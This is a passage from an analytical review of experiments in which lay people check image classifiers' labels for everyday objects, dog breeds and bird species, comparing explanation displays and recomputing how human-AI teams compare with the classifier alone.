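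Voting can't supply knowledge that none of the voters have. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) found that volunteers who know birds well were significantly more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers. Even experts find birds hard. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) cite estimates that experts are between 93% and 95.6% accurate on the 200 species in CUB-200.

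With birds, the number of classes is hard to separate from their similarity. *Birdsnap* (2014), which presents a digital field guide to 500 North American species, points out that adding subcategories to one everyday category makes the subcategories look more alike, and some sets become almost indistinguishable.

Some reference labels are wrong too. Bird experts working with Van Horn and colleagues found that at least 4% of the class labels in popular collections such as CUB-200 and ImageNet were wrong. *Bugs in the Data*, which examined all of ImageNet's wildlife classes, found much higher error rates for other animals than for birds. ImageNet's dog labels may be an exception. Shankar and colleagues consider them high quality because they come from descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, often written by the dog's owner.

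These errors matter most when a study of checking uses a very accurate classifier. If the classifier disagrees with the reference labels on 5% of photographs and 4% of the reference labels are wrong, most of the disagreements could be due to wrong reference labels. In those cases, the study would count a checker who accepted the classifier's correct answer as over-relying on it.

### Asking whether a photograph contains a class

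ImageNet's creators built the collection largely from yes-or-no judgements, which are the closest that ordinary labelling comes to verification. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. The creators searched the web for a class, for example "whippet", and showed workers a grid of the results with a description of the class and a link to Wikipedia. Workers selected every photograph that contained a whippet, whatever else was in it, and a photograph went into the collection if a large enough majority selected it. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier alone, but the workers didn't know what the other classes were, so they couldn't tell which similar breeds they needed to rule out.

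To find out how readily people accept other labels, Tsipras and colleagues repeated the task with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they combined the reference label with the top five guesses from each of ten networks, which gave about 14 different labels, and asked workers about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers selected another label at least as often as the reference label.

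That figure doesn't measure how often people accept wrong labels, because some of the other labels were right. In 2,156 of the photographs, there were objects from more than one class. Some pairs of classes, such as "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", also barely differ. But even if another label did as well as the reference label in every photograph with several objects, that would leave roughly 1,800 in which workers saw one object and accepted a rival name for it at least as readily. Each photograph also had about 13 rival labels, any of which could do well, while a person checking a classifier sees only one. The result is fairly strong evidence that lay people accept plausible wrong names, but it doesn't give a value for r.

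Part of the problem is how workers are asked. When Tsipras and colleagues showed new workers the most popular labels for a photograph side by side and asked for one label per object, the workers chose far fewer labels, evidently because they could see the alternatives. Their choice for the main object still matched the reference label on only about 80% of the photographs. Photographs with several objects account for roughly a third of the mismatches. The workers also confused classes within broad groups more than a network did, particularly fine-grained classes such as dog breeds.

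The same data support the prediction that a better classifier's errors are harder to catch. The more accurate networks made fewer errors that workers would reject, and workers selected the best networks' labels almost as often as the reference labels. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady share of major errors in the 2022 review, which compared two networks that were already very accurate and used a panel that had studied the class definitions.

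Crowd workers can also be too strict. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five raters judged each label that the researchers proposed for a photograph. Under a simple majority vote, 90.8% of the labels that the raters kept were right, but they kept only 71.8% of all the right labels, so a was about 0.72 for the group. These percentages alone don't determine r, which also depends on how many of the proposed labels were wrong. Because animals were harder to judge, the researchers counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote for animal labels.

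### A better interface for dog breeds

Krause and colleagues tested whether a better way of asking could help lay people with similar classes. They needed more labelled photographs of 120 dog breeds and designed an interface in which a worker judged a batch of photographs for one breed at a time. The interface had four main features:

- Photographs of the breed showed how much its members vary.
- Photographs of the two breeds that the network most often confused with it showed where the breed ends.
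- Keeping to one breed let workers learn it as they went along.
- Photographs with known answers, mixed into the batch, triggered a pop-up message as soon as a worker got one wrong.

The photographs of rival breeds let the worker compare similar classes, which a checker usually cannot do. Someone who sees only Bernese mountain dogs may identify them by the colour pattern of the coat, but the Entlebucher and the Appenzeller have much the same pattern. With all three on the screen, the worker can see that hair length is a better guide.

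For comparison, workers answered other questions using a standard interface with only the breed's name, a description and a link to an image search. All the questions were difficult yes-or-no questions about photographs that a classifier had got wrong. With the new interface, the error rate fell from 28.5% to 23.8%, and the time per photograph fell from 4.1 to 1.68 seconds. Krause and colleagues changed all the features at once, so the result doesn't show how much the rival breeds contributed. The gain in speed could come largely from the batches, since a worker who has just checked 20 photographs for pugs doesn't need to study the breed again.

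Workers still got almost one question in four wrong. We can't tell from this whether they would improve on a classifier, because the figure combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected labels. If both a and r were 76.2%, break-even accuracy would also be 76.2%, and the workers would do more harm than good with any classifier more accurate than that. But the questions covered only photographs that had fooled a classifier. Workers would presumably accept more of the correct labels on ordinary photographs, which would raise the break-even point.

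Krause and colleagues chose each final label by a majority vote of three people. If each person were wrong 23.8% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time. The actual error rate for dogs is likely to be higher, because a dog that closely resembles another breed can mislead all three people.

These workers also answered a neutral question about a breed. Measuring how a classifier's suggestion changes people's answers requires an experiment in which they know the label comes from a classifier.

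## Accept-or-reject experiments: everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen and colleagues, whose study included the lorikeet trial, ran the same accept-or-reject task twice, once with photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and once with photographs of the 120 dog breeds in Stanford Dogs. In the instructions, they introduced the classifier as a robot called Sam and asked participants to agree or disagree with its guesses.

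### How the experiment worked

The classifier was ResNet-34, a modest network even in 2021, which labels 73.31% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers used it for both tasks.

Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and were required only to have English as their first language. Each person answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 questions without it. Before each question, they saw the definition and sample photographs described earlier.

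Of the 40 answers, only 30 counted, because the other ten were hidden attention checks, five with a plainly correct label and five with a plainly wrong one. In the ImageNet task, the researchers kept only people who got all ten right, but in the dog task they accepted eight out of ten. This left 320 lay users, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for dogs. The results therefore describe people who were paying attention, and an unfiltered group would probably do worse.

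The looser filter for dogs could also have widened the gap of about 11 points between the tasks, but probably only slightly. Someone clicking at random would pass it about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the ImageNet filter. Even if one in ten of the participants who passed the dog filter had clicked at random, the group's average would have dropped by little more than one point.

Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the confidence score. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other four groups also saw one extra display:

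- a GradCAM heatmap
- an Extremal Perturbation heatmap
- a salient-object map, which highlights the main object in the photograph and takes no account of the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class

Each group had between 30 and 35 people, and about two people in each group saw any given photograph.

For each task, the researchers chose 300 unaltered photographs and sorted them into three difficulty levels, based on the network's confidence score and whether its label was correct. "Easy" photographs had a correct label with a score of at least 0.8 or a wrong label with a score below 0.3. "Hard" photographs had a correct label with a score below 0.3 or a wrong label with a score of at least 0.8. "Medium" photographs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Each level had 50 correct and 50 wrong labels. The researchers then added 150 photographs that they had altered to make the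 network fail. Overall, only a third of the labels were correct, so a participant who always answered No would have scored about 67%.

This design made the confidence score useless to participants. Among the unaltered photographs, a label with a score of 0.8 or more was right exactly half the time. In the original collections, such labels were right about 92% of the time for ImageNet and 94% for dogs. Participants who noticed how often Sam was wrong despite a high score may have become more sceptical than they would be in ordinary use.

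### Correct labels and wrong labels

With only the confidence score to help them, people accepted 85.62% of the correct labels on ImageNet and rejected 60.80% of the wrong ones. On dogs, these rates were 75.14% and 41.71%. The table gives both rates for all five groups, on unaltered photographs.

| Display | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
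|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Salient-object map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

No group rejected even half of the wrong dog labels. People also rejected correct labels more often for dogs than for ImageNet, so they weren't simply more trusting with dogs. In signal detection terms, the score-only group's sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones, was 1.34 on ImageNet and only 0.47 on dogs. Their criterion (c), which measures willingness to say Yes, barely changed, from −0.39 to −0.44.

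At these rates, break-even accuracy is about 81% for ImageNet and 63% for dogs. ResNet-34 is right about 73% of the time on ImageNet, so checking should help. It is right about 77% of the time on dog photographs, so checking should give worse results than accepting every label.

That comparison is rough because the test set contained a far higher share of hard photographs than the original collections do. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* gives the original share of each kind of photograph in its appendix, so the rates can be reweighted. After reweighting, the score-only group's acceptance of correct labels rises to about 91% on ImageNet and 85% on dogs, while its rejection of wrong labels stays near 62% on ImageNet and falls to 37% on dogs. Break-even becomes about 88% for ImageNet and 71% for dogs. The network's accuracy on the same kinds of photograph was 77.7% for ImageNet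 and 82.5% for dogs, so the conclusion for each task stays the same.

### Why neighbours hurt in the test and helped in the estimate

Nguyen and colleagues used these shares to estimate how often each group would decide correctly on the natural mix of unaltered photographs. They estimated 84.79% for the score-only group on ImageNet and 76.45% on dogs. The best ImageNet group, which saw GradCAM heatmaps, reached 88.77%. On dogs, people shown nearest neighbours did best by a clear margin, at 82.88%.

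Yet on the balanced set of unaltered dog photographs, the neighbours group had scored slightly below the score-only group, at 56.73% against 58.33%. The reversal comes almost entirely from photographs that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. People with neighbours accepted these labels 97.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for people with only the score. Such photographs made up a sixth of the balanced set but 71% of the natural mix. In the natural-mix estimate, they raise the neighbours group by nearly eight points relative to the score-only group, while its poorer performance on other photographs lowers it by only about one.

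Showing neighbours did not improve sensitivity (d′). On dogs, d′ was 0.47 without neighbours and 0.39 with them, while c went from −0.44 without them to −0.63 with them. Neighbours mainly made people more willing to say Yes, which helps when most labels are right.

The neighbours were more useful on ImageNet, where people who saw them accepted more correct labels and rejected more wrong ones, which raised d′ from 1.34 to 1.58. In one photograph, the network had confused an African chameleon with a walking stick (the insect), and the three neighbours showed the difference clearly. The neighbours could also help people confirm a correct label that looked doubtful. For example, when the network recognised partly hidden African hunting dogs, the neighbours showed them clearly in close-up.

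When the network predicts the wrong dog breed, the neighbours shown from that breed tend to look like the dog in question. When it called an Eskimo dog a malamute, the user saw three real malamutes that a lay person could hardly tell from the dog in the photograph, so the examples in effect supported the wrong answer.

The GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps had a similar weakness. They often highlighted a dog's whole face, which Nguyen and colleagues think made wrong labels more persuasive. People shown the salient-object map rejected the most wrong dog labels, but they also rejected the most correct ones, and their d′ of 0.46 was about the same as for people shown no map. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the extra rejections to the poor quality of the salient-object maps.

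Heatmaps that located the object more accurately were not much more useful either. The correlation between standard measures of how well GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation locate the object and how often people decided correctly never exceeded 0.22, and on dogs it was close to zero. An earlier user study with dogs, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), doesn't provide comparable acceptance and rejection rates because participants judged whole classifiers. They saw labels and heatmaps for four breeds at a time and said whether the model was ready to be sold.

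Nearly all of GradCAM's four-point advantage over the score alone on ImageNet comes from confident, correct labels, of which the GradCAM group accepted 98.0% and the score-only group 92.2%. With about 100 answers in each group, that is two rejections against eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The equivalent difference for neighbours on dogs (three rejections against 16) is more convincing.

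### The altered photographs

In the dog task, explanations lowered accuracy mostly on the altered photographs. Over all 450 dog photographs, the score-only group was correct 61.71% of the time, compared with 57.20% for people with neighbours and 56.67% for people with Extremal Perturbation. Both differences were statistically significant. The score-only group rejected about 68% of the labels on altered dog photographs and the neighbours group about 58%, as estimated from the overall and unaltered results. Neighbours again helped on altered ImageNet photographs, where people who had them rejected 75% of the labels, compared with about 71% for the score-only group.

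The score-only group rejected the network's labels for the altered dogs much more often than it rejected the network's ordinary mistakes (68% against 42%), although Nguyen and colleagues describe the altered dogs as very hard for people. One plausible reason is that the alterations sometimes led the network to choose a breed it would not normally confuse with the right one, as when it called a cocker spaniel a Bedlington terrier. If so, its ordinary mistakes, which are the ones a checker would see in normal use, would involve breeds that look more alike.

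The researchers assumed that the classifier alone would score 0% on the altered photographs, which is true if every label is accepted. An automatic cut-off that rejected low-confidence labels would have done better, because the researchers also divided these photographs into easy, medium and hard, and if they used the same confidence bands as before, a third of the labels had a confidence score below 0.3.

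### A like-for-like comparison with the classifier alone

The study's best-known conclusion is that people and the classifier together beat the classifier alone on ImageNet but usually not on dogs. The AI-only baseline accepts a label if its score is at or above a cut-off and otherwise rejects it. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the best cut-offs (0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs), this baseline decides correctly 80.79% of the time on ImageNet and 81.14% on dogs.

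However, the researchers scored the baseline on the full range of photographs but scored people only on photographs in three confidence bands. The bands left out scores from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, which covered about 20% of the ImageNet photographs and 22% of the dogs, although the researchers had suggested that few photographs fell there. An automatic rule would have been right on only about 65% of the omitted ImageNet photographs.

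The published figures are detailed enough to recompute the baseline on the same three bands. Either cut-off accepts every label scoring 0.8 or more and rejects every label below 0.3, so the baseline's accuracy is the share of correct labels in the top band and the share of wrong labels in the bottom band. In the middle band, a cut-off of 0.40 would accept every label and be right on the 3,047 correct ImageNet labels. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 improves accuracy over all 48,203 photographs by 1.35 percentage points, or about 650 more correct decisions, all of them in the middle band. The baseline is therefore right on about 3,700 of that band's 6,648 photographs, or 56%.

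Adding up the three bands gives 84.8% for ImageNet. The same method gives about 85.0% for dogs. The dog result could be off by a few tenths of a percentage point because the published figures seem to include some photographs that the researchers excluded from the trials. The table compares these results with the estimates for people.

| Correct decisions, natural mix | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
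| Accepting every label | 77.7% | 82.5% |
| AI-only, as published (all photographs) | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| AI-only, same three bands as the people | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| People, score only | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| People, salient-object map | 86.9% | 75.1% |
| People, Extremal Perturbation | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| People, GradCAM | 88.8% | 79.8% |
| People, three neighbours | 88.2% | 82.9% |

The four-point gain on ImageNet from letting people decide with only the confidence score disappears. Checking labels still beats accepting all of them by at least seven points, and people who see an extra display still do two to four points better than the automatic rule. Those smaller leads are less certain because each estimate has a standard error of one to two points, or more after accounting for each person having answered 30 questions.

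For dogs, the corrected baseline strengthens the case against relying on non-experts to check labels. On the natural mix, every group now does worse than the automatic rule, which accepts any label with a score of at least 50%. This includes the neighbours group, which did better than the rule in the published comparison. The neighbours group does about as well as accepting every label would, and the other four groups do worse than that.

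The researchers discarded 71 photographs of dogs that the network had labelled as something other than a dog. Anyone could reject those labels at a glance, so discarding them made the dog task slightly harder than real checking. But these photographs were only about 5% of the network's errors on dogs and 1.2% of the total, so including them could not have closed the eight-point gap.

How people would have done in the omitted bands is unknown. There is some reason to think they would have compared well with the automatic rule on ImageNet, because they did so in the middle band, where the network was unsure. This table compares the score-only group with the AI-only baseline.

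| Confidence score | ImageNet: people | ImageNet: AI-only | Dogs: people | Dogs: AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 89% | 92% | 83% | 94% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 73% | 56% | 54% | about 54% |
| Below 0.3 | 78% | 79% | 66% | 74% |

On ImageNet, people were much better than the rule in the middle band and somewhat worse when the network was confident. The two effects cancel out because confident labels make up nearly three quarters of the total. If the rule decided the top and bottom bands and people judged only the middle one, correct decisions would rise from 84.8% to about 87.8%, and people would have to check only 17% of the photographs. This assumes people would judge the middle band as well on its own as they did in the mixed test.

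The same arrangement would make almost no difference for dogs. When the network was unsure of the breed, the score-only group did about as well as the rule, and both were close to chance. The GradCAM group did somewhat better, at about 60%, but that figure is based on only about 200 answers.

### Wrong labels that may have been right

Some of the wrong labels that people accepted on ImageNet were arguably correct. Nguyen and colleagues examined the medium photographs for which the neighbours group accepted a network label that didn't match the reference label. About 63% of these photographs had a debatable reference label.

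In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabelled photographs from 625 ImageNet classes, including the dog breeds. About 40% of the photographs had more than one valid label, and about 5% fit no ImageNet class. People therefore probably rejected more than 61% of the ImageNet labels that were actually wrong.

The same correction is probably smaller for dogs, because a photograph of one dog seldom has a second valid breed label and ImageNet's dog labels are thought to be fairly reliable. If so, the real gap between the two tasks is wider than the measured one. This is hard to confirm because ordinary raters cannot settle the question. *Are we done with ImageNet?* let raters answer "undecidable" when reviewing models' apparent mistakes, and concluded that measuring progress on fine-grained classes may need labels from experts.

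### Did it help to know the breed?

Before each trial, participants said whether they already knew the class. They said they did in about 79% of the ImageNet trials and 43% of the dog trials. This difference may explain much of the gap, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that lay users lack the knowledge to identify dog breeds.

Knowing a breed made little difference to people's accuracy. In the score-only group, accuracy was 61.88% for known breeds and 61.59% for unknown ones. The difference was under two percentage points in four of the five groups and 2.2 points in the other, and in three of the five, people did slightly worse with breeds they knew. On ImageNet, people were between 0.5 and 6.4 points more accurate with classes they knew.

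Score-only participants were also more accurate on ImageNet classes they did not know (69.89%) than on dog breeds they knew. If the ImageNet participants had known as few of their classes as the dog participants did, and nothing else had changed, their accuracy would have fallen from 72.4% to about 71.2%, which is only about one point of the nearly 11-point gap between the two groups.

This is fairly good evidence that recognising the name is not what matters most, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless. Someone who has only heard of the malamute, or seen one in a film, may say they know it but be unable to tell it from an Eskimo dog. The definition and sample photographs also gave everyone some knowledge of the predicted class, which probably narrowed the difference. The researchers asked only about the predicted class, not about the breed actually in the photograph.

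The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, on the ImageNet version. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.00% of the time. Lay users scored 76.08% and 72.58% with the same displays, so there is no sign that understanding how a classifier or heatmap works makes someone a better checker. Like lay users, the experts did better with neighbours than with heatmaps, but with so few people this is only suggestive. Nobody in the study was recruited for knowing dogs, and a group of breeders or judges would have been a much better test of how far familiarity with the classes helps.

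### What the gap says about the number of classes

People found it easier to check labels for photographs from 1,000 classes than from 120. If having more classes makes checking harder, some other difference between the tasks must have outweighed that effect.

The comparison could hardly have revealed an effect of list length, even a large one, because ResNet-34 chose from the same 1,000 classes in both tasks and participants never had to search a list in either. The tasks differed in the range of their photographs. The ImageNet task included subjects as varied as caldrons and monasteries, with dogs in perhaps one photograph in eight, while the other task contained only dogs.

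The remaining explanations are similarity and familiarity, and the two collections differ in both. The answers about known and unknown breeds suggest that similarity is the larger cause, and so does the fact that neighbours stopped helping once the wrong class looked like the right one. Both pieces of evidence are indirect, since the researchers did not vary either factor while holding the other fixed.

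The results are also specific to one classifier, ResNet-34. Image models tested in *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (2026) are right about 87% of the time on Stanford Dogs, and a fine-tuned vision-language model (which takes both pictures and text) reaches 87.6% in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026). If people rejected 37% of such a model's wrong labels, as the score-only group did in the natural mix, they would have to accept more than 94% of its correct labels to improve on the model. That group accepted 85% of ResNet-34's correct labels. The newer models' errors may be harder or easier to spot than ResNet-34's, so the 94% figure is only a guide.

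A cleaner experiment would use one set of dog photographs and vary only which wrong breeds the participants saw. Some wrong labels would name a similar-looking breed and others an obviously different one, with familiar and unfamiliar breeds in both groups. To test the effect of the number of classes, the researchers could then have the classifier choose from either 10 or 120 breeds and compare errors in which the wrong breed looked equally similar to the correct one. If participants rejected these errors at the same rate in both conditions, the number of classes would matter only because a larger set includes more similar breeds.

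## Accept-or-reject experiments: everyday objects and bird species

Two of the three researchers behind the dog experiment ran a similar comparison with birds a year later. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) tested a new kind of explanation, which marks the parts of two photographs that a classifier has matched. More than 700 lay users accepted or rejected labels for either ImageNet photographs or photographs of the 200 bird species in CUB-200. On birds, the new explanations helped people catch more of the classifiers' mistakes but also made them reject more correct labels, and this harm outweighs the benefit at the classifiers' real error rates.

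### How the experiment worked

Each collection had six groups of about 60 people, and each group saw a different display. Each person judged 30 labels, about half of them wrong. As in the dog experiment, ImageNet participants first saw a definition and three samples of the predicted class, while bird participants saw six samples of the predicted species. The researchers screened out careless participants with questions that had an obvious answer.

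All the classifiers used ResNet-50, a somewhat larger network from the same family as the one in the dog experiment. For birds, the researchers started with a version already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, and trained only a new final layer for the 200 species.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also dealt with some of the problems in ImageNet's reference labels by using the corrected labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, which allow a photograph several right answers. According to the study's code page, *visual correspondence XAI*, they also removed greyscale pictures, low-resolution pictures and duplicates of training photographs, which left 44,424 photographs. Some debatable cases remained. For example, three people accepted "bookshop" for a photograph labelled "library" and "bookcase", and the researchers counted all three as wrong.

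The researchers deliberately included many hard photographs in the dog experiment, but the object and bird trials resemble the full collections except for their even split between correct and wrong labels. For example, 39% of ResNet-50's wrong bird labels in the trials had a confidence score of at least 0.75, compared with 38% in the full collection. Readers can therefore apply the acceptance and rejection rates to a realistic mix of correct and wrong labels without reweighting them by difficulty.

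### Classifiers that match patches

ResNet-50 computes its label and confidence score in the usual way, and the people who judged its labels saw no explanation. The second classifier, kNN, finds the 20 training photographs most similar to the new one and assigns the most common label among them. Its confidence score is the share of the 20 that have that label. The people who judged kNN's labels saw the five most similar photographs, which this section calls plain neighbours.

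The other two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, start with the 50 training photographs most similar to the new one. They divide every photograph into a grid of 49 patches and match patches in the new photograph with patches in the similar ones, such as one bird's head with another's. EMD-Corr does this by finding the least total change needed to turn one set of patches into the other, a measure called the earth mover's distance. CHM-Corr uses a separate network trained to find matching points. Both then rank the 50 photographs by their five best-matching pairs of patches and predict the most common class among the top 20.

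People judging these labels saw the five top-ranked photographs with the matched patches marked in coloured boxes, so they could compare beak with beak or neck with neck. Two further groups saw the same re-ranked neighbours without the boxes. These groups show what the boxes add, because the classifier and the neighbours stay the same.

### What people accepted and rejected

Without explanations, people decided correctly on 81.56% of the ImageNet trials and 65.50% of the bird trials. Taesiri and colleagues report both rates for each group in their appendix.

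| Display | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Birds: correct labels accepted | Birds: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 92.1% | 70.3% | 89.8% | 41.2% |
| Plain neighbours | 94.5% | 56.2% | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| EMD neighbours, no boxes | 94.7% | 59.8% | 92.9% | 35.4% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 93.6% | 63.1% | 84.9% | 50.3% |
| CHM neighbours, no boxes | 96.0% | 58.7% | 92.7% | 38.8% |
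| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 94.7% | 59.8% | 86.0% | 53.5% |

The group without explanations rejected 41.2% of wrong bird labels, almost the same as the 41.7% that people rejected in the dog experiment. Sensitivity (d′) without explanations was 1.05 for birds and 1.94 for ImageNet. Bird species look more alike and are less familiar than most ImageNet classes, and either or both of these differences could explain the gap, as with dogs.

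The mistakes people missed most often were between very similar species. When shown plain neighbours, people failed to reject "western gull" for a California gull 21 times and "American crow" for a fish crow 12 times. Similar classes also caused trouble within ImageNet. Among the ImageNet cases that people nearly always got wrong, the largest broad group was carnivores, with 352 cases, and most of the classes in that group were dog breeds. The next largest group had 76 cases.

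### What the coloured boxes changed

CHM-Corr appears to work well on birds. Its users rejected 53.45% of wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for people given no explanation and 33.22% for people shown plain nearest neighbours. They judged 69.7% of all bird trials correctly, the highest accuracy of any group.

However, people who saw the same CHM neighbours without boxes rejected 38.8% of wrong labels and accepted 92.7% of correct ones. Adding the boxes raised the rejection rate for wrong labels by about 15 points and lowered the acceptance rate for correct ones by about seven. EMD-Corr's boxes had almost the same effects. Neither kind of box made people better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.17 with and without the CHM boxes, and 1.04 with the EMD boxes compared with 1.09 without them. The criterion (c) rose from about −0.9 to −0.5 in both cases, which means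 people became much less willing to say Yes. On a balanced test set, that shift alone is enough to raise accuracy.

Taesiri and colleagues suggest another reason why plain neighbours mislead people. In bird photographs that everyone with plain neighbours had judged wrongly and everyone with CHM-Corr had judged correctly, the plain neighbours were more alike than CHM-Corr's. Five nearly identical birds might well make a wrong label look convincing. But the researchers chose these photographs because of how people had judged them. Another group saw the same re-ranked neighbours as the CHM-Corr group, without the boxes, and rejected only about six percentage points more wrong labels than the plain-neighbours group. Most of CHM-Corr's 20-point lead over plain neighbours must therefore come from the boxes.

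The boxes probably made people compare details they would otherwise have missed. The classifier called one grasshopper sparrow a Brewer's sparrow. All four people shown plain neighbours accepted the label, and both people shown CHM-Corr rejected it. Comparing details can also raise doubts about a correct label, especially when the boxes miss the useful ones. All three people who judged one correctly labelled California gull with CHM-Corr rejected the label. The boxes had missed the tips of the wings, and the black tips of the legs were hidden. A follow-up study, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), also notes that CHM-Corr sometimes matches patches of background.

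### Why the explanations did not help with familiar things

On ImageNet, every explanation lowered the share of wrong labels that people rejected, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and slightly raised the share of correct labels they accepted. Sensitivity stayed between 1.76 and 1.97 with explanations, compared with 1.94 without one. The boxes had far less effect than they did on birds.

This makes sense if people already know what the objects look like. Someone who can recognise a tow truck has little to learn from five photographs of taxis, but the photographs may still make the wrong label seem more reasonable. In one trial, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled a tow truck "cab". Everyone who saw the label without an explanation rejected it, while three of the six people who saw neighbours, with or without boxes, accepted it. People have no clear mental picture of an unfamiliar bird, so the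 display has much more influence on how strictly they judge the label.

### Different groups judged different mistakes

The comparison with the no-explanation group has a serious weakness. Each classifier made its own mistakes, so people judging ResNet-50's labels did not see the same wrong labels as people judging CHM-Corr's.

For birds, about 39% of ResNet-50's wrong labels had a score of at least 0.75, compared with 6% of CHM-Corr's. People without an explanation rejected 75% of wrong labels with scores below 0.35, 49% of those with scores between 0.35 and 0.75, and 24% of those with scores of 0.75 or more. If they had rejected CHM-Corr's wrong labels at the same rate in each score range, they would have rejected about 52% of them, almost as many as CHM-Corr's users did.

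This adjustment is rough because ResNet-50's score is a softmax share and CHM-Corr's is a share of votes, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing for both. Still, most of the 12-point gap between CHM-Corr and no explanation could be due to the choice of mistakes. The comparisons with and without boxes avoid this problem, so they are the study's best evidence about what an explanation does.

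### The ranking at real error rates

In normal use, 83% to 86% of the classifiers' bird labels are correct. The next table applies each group's two rates to the accuracy of the classifier that group judged. The last column gives the AI-only baseline at each classifier's best cut-off, calculated from the published accuracy at each cut-off.

| Correct decisions on birds | Balanced trials | Real error rate | Accepting every label | AI-only |
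|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 82.9% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Plain neighbours | 64.7% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| EMD neighbours, no boxes | 64.1% | 84.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 67.6% | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| CHM neighbours, no boxes | 65.7% | 83.7% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% |

The two displays with boxes fall from first and second place to the bottom, and plain neighbours rise from second-last to first. This is because CHM-Corr's users catch more wrong labels than people with plain neighbours do, but also reject many more correct ones. Out of 1,000 bird photographs, CHM-Corr would label 833 correctly and 167 wrongly. Its users would catch 89 of the wrong labels but also reject 117 of the correct ones. kNN would label 855 correctly and 145 wrongly, and people with plain neighbours would catch only 48 of the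 wrong labels but reject just 32 of the correct ones.

Users of plain neighbours also had the highest sensitivity on birds (d′ of 1.35), though the particular photographs may account for part of that. Their criterion of −1.11 was close to −1.31, the best value for that classifier under the earlier formula. CHM-Corr's users had a criterion of −0.50, far from their best value of −1.38. So the users of plain neighbours, who appeared too trusting in the experiment, were about as trusting as they should be when most labels are correct.

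The roughly seven-point gap between plain neighbours and the displays with boxes is too large to be chance, since its standard error is a little over one point. The 1.6-point gain over accepting every label is less certain. Its standard error would be about 0.6 points if all answers were independent, but it is larger because each person gave 30 answers. Even the plain-neighbours group does no better than the automatic rule.

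On ImageNet, the same calculation gives all six groups between 87.7% and 89.3%. Accepting every label would give 82% to 83%, and the automatic rule would give about 86%. The differences between displays nearly disappear, and people do better than both alternatives whichever display they use.

Taesiri and colleagues conclude the opposite about ImageNet, that letting people decide every case is less accurate than leaving all the decisions to the model. But they compared people's accuracy on trials where half the labels were wrong with the model's accuracy on the full collection, where about 17% were wrong. On the trials that people judged, people were right 81.5% of the time, while the automatic rule with its usual cut-off for ResNet-50 (0.45) would have been right about 70% of the time.

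These results depend on the classifiers being fairly weak. Break-even accuracy for the six ImageNet groups lies between 90% and 94%, and the best network in the 2022 review of ImageNet errors reached 98.6%. If people kept the same acceptance and rejection rates with such a network, checking all its labels would do more harm than good.

### Leaving confident labels to the model

Taesiri and colleagues also considered a second arrangement, in which the model decides when it is confident and people check only the other labels. They did not run new trials. Instead, they estimated the result from the answers they already had, using this formula:

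team accuracy = X · A + (1 − X) · H

X is the share of photographs with a score at or above the cut-off, A is the classifier's accuracy on those photographs, and H is people's accuracy on the rest. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a cut-off of 0.45, X is 88.5%, A is 89.15% and H is 84.62%, so the team is right 88.63% of the time.

The researchers set aside 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 bird photographs to find the cut-offs at which the automatic rule did best, then applied them to the remaining photographs, about 42,000 from ImageNet and 4,700 of birds. They report that teams beat the AI-only baseline by an average of 2.11 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.02 on birds. The figures below come from the published results for each cut-off, again using the one at which the automatic rule did best.

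| Classifier | ImageNet: AI-only | ImageNet: team | Birds: AI-only | Birds: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| kNN | 86.0% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| EMD-Corr | 86.0% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| CHM-Corr | 85.7% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 86.3% |

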